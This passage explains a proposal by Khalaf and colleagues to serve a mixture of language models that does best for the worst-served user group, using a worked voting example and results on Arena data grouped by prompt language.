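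Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mixture of models that does as well as possible in the group it serves worst. Suppose English speakers prefer X to Y by 70–30, everyone else prefers Y to X by 70–30, and 60% of users speak English. X wins the combined vote with 54%, but it gets only 30% in the second group. If a provider instead serves X and Y half the time each, the mixture gets at least 40% against either model in both groups. (Against X among English speakers, it scores 50% when it serves X and 30% when it serves Y.)

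On the Arena data, the best choice for all voters combined was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The choice that protected the worst-served language group was a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The mixture raised the lowest group's win rate on votes set aside for testing, while the best-served groups lost a little. The method needs a group label for every vote, and prompt language was the only one available in the Arena data. It also produces a set of models instead of a ranking, so it is more useful to a company that can offer several models than to one that has to choose a single default.
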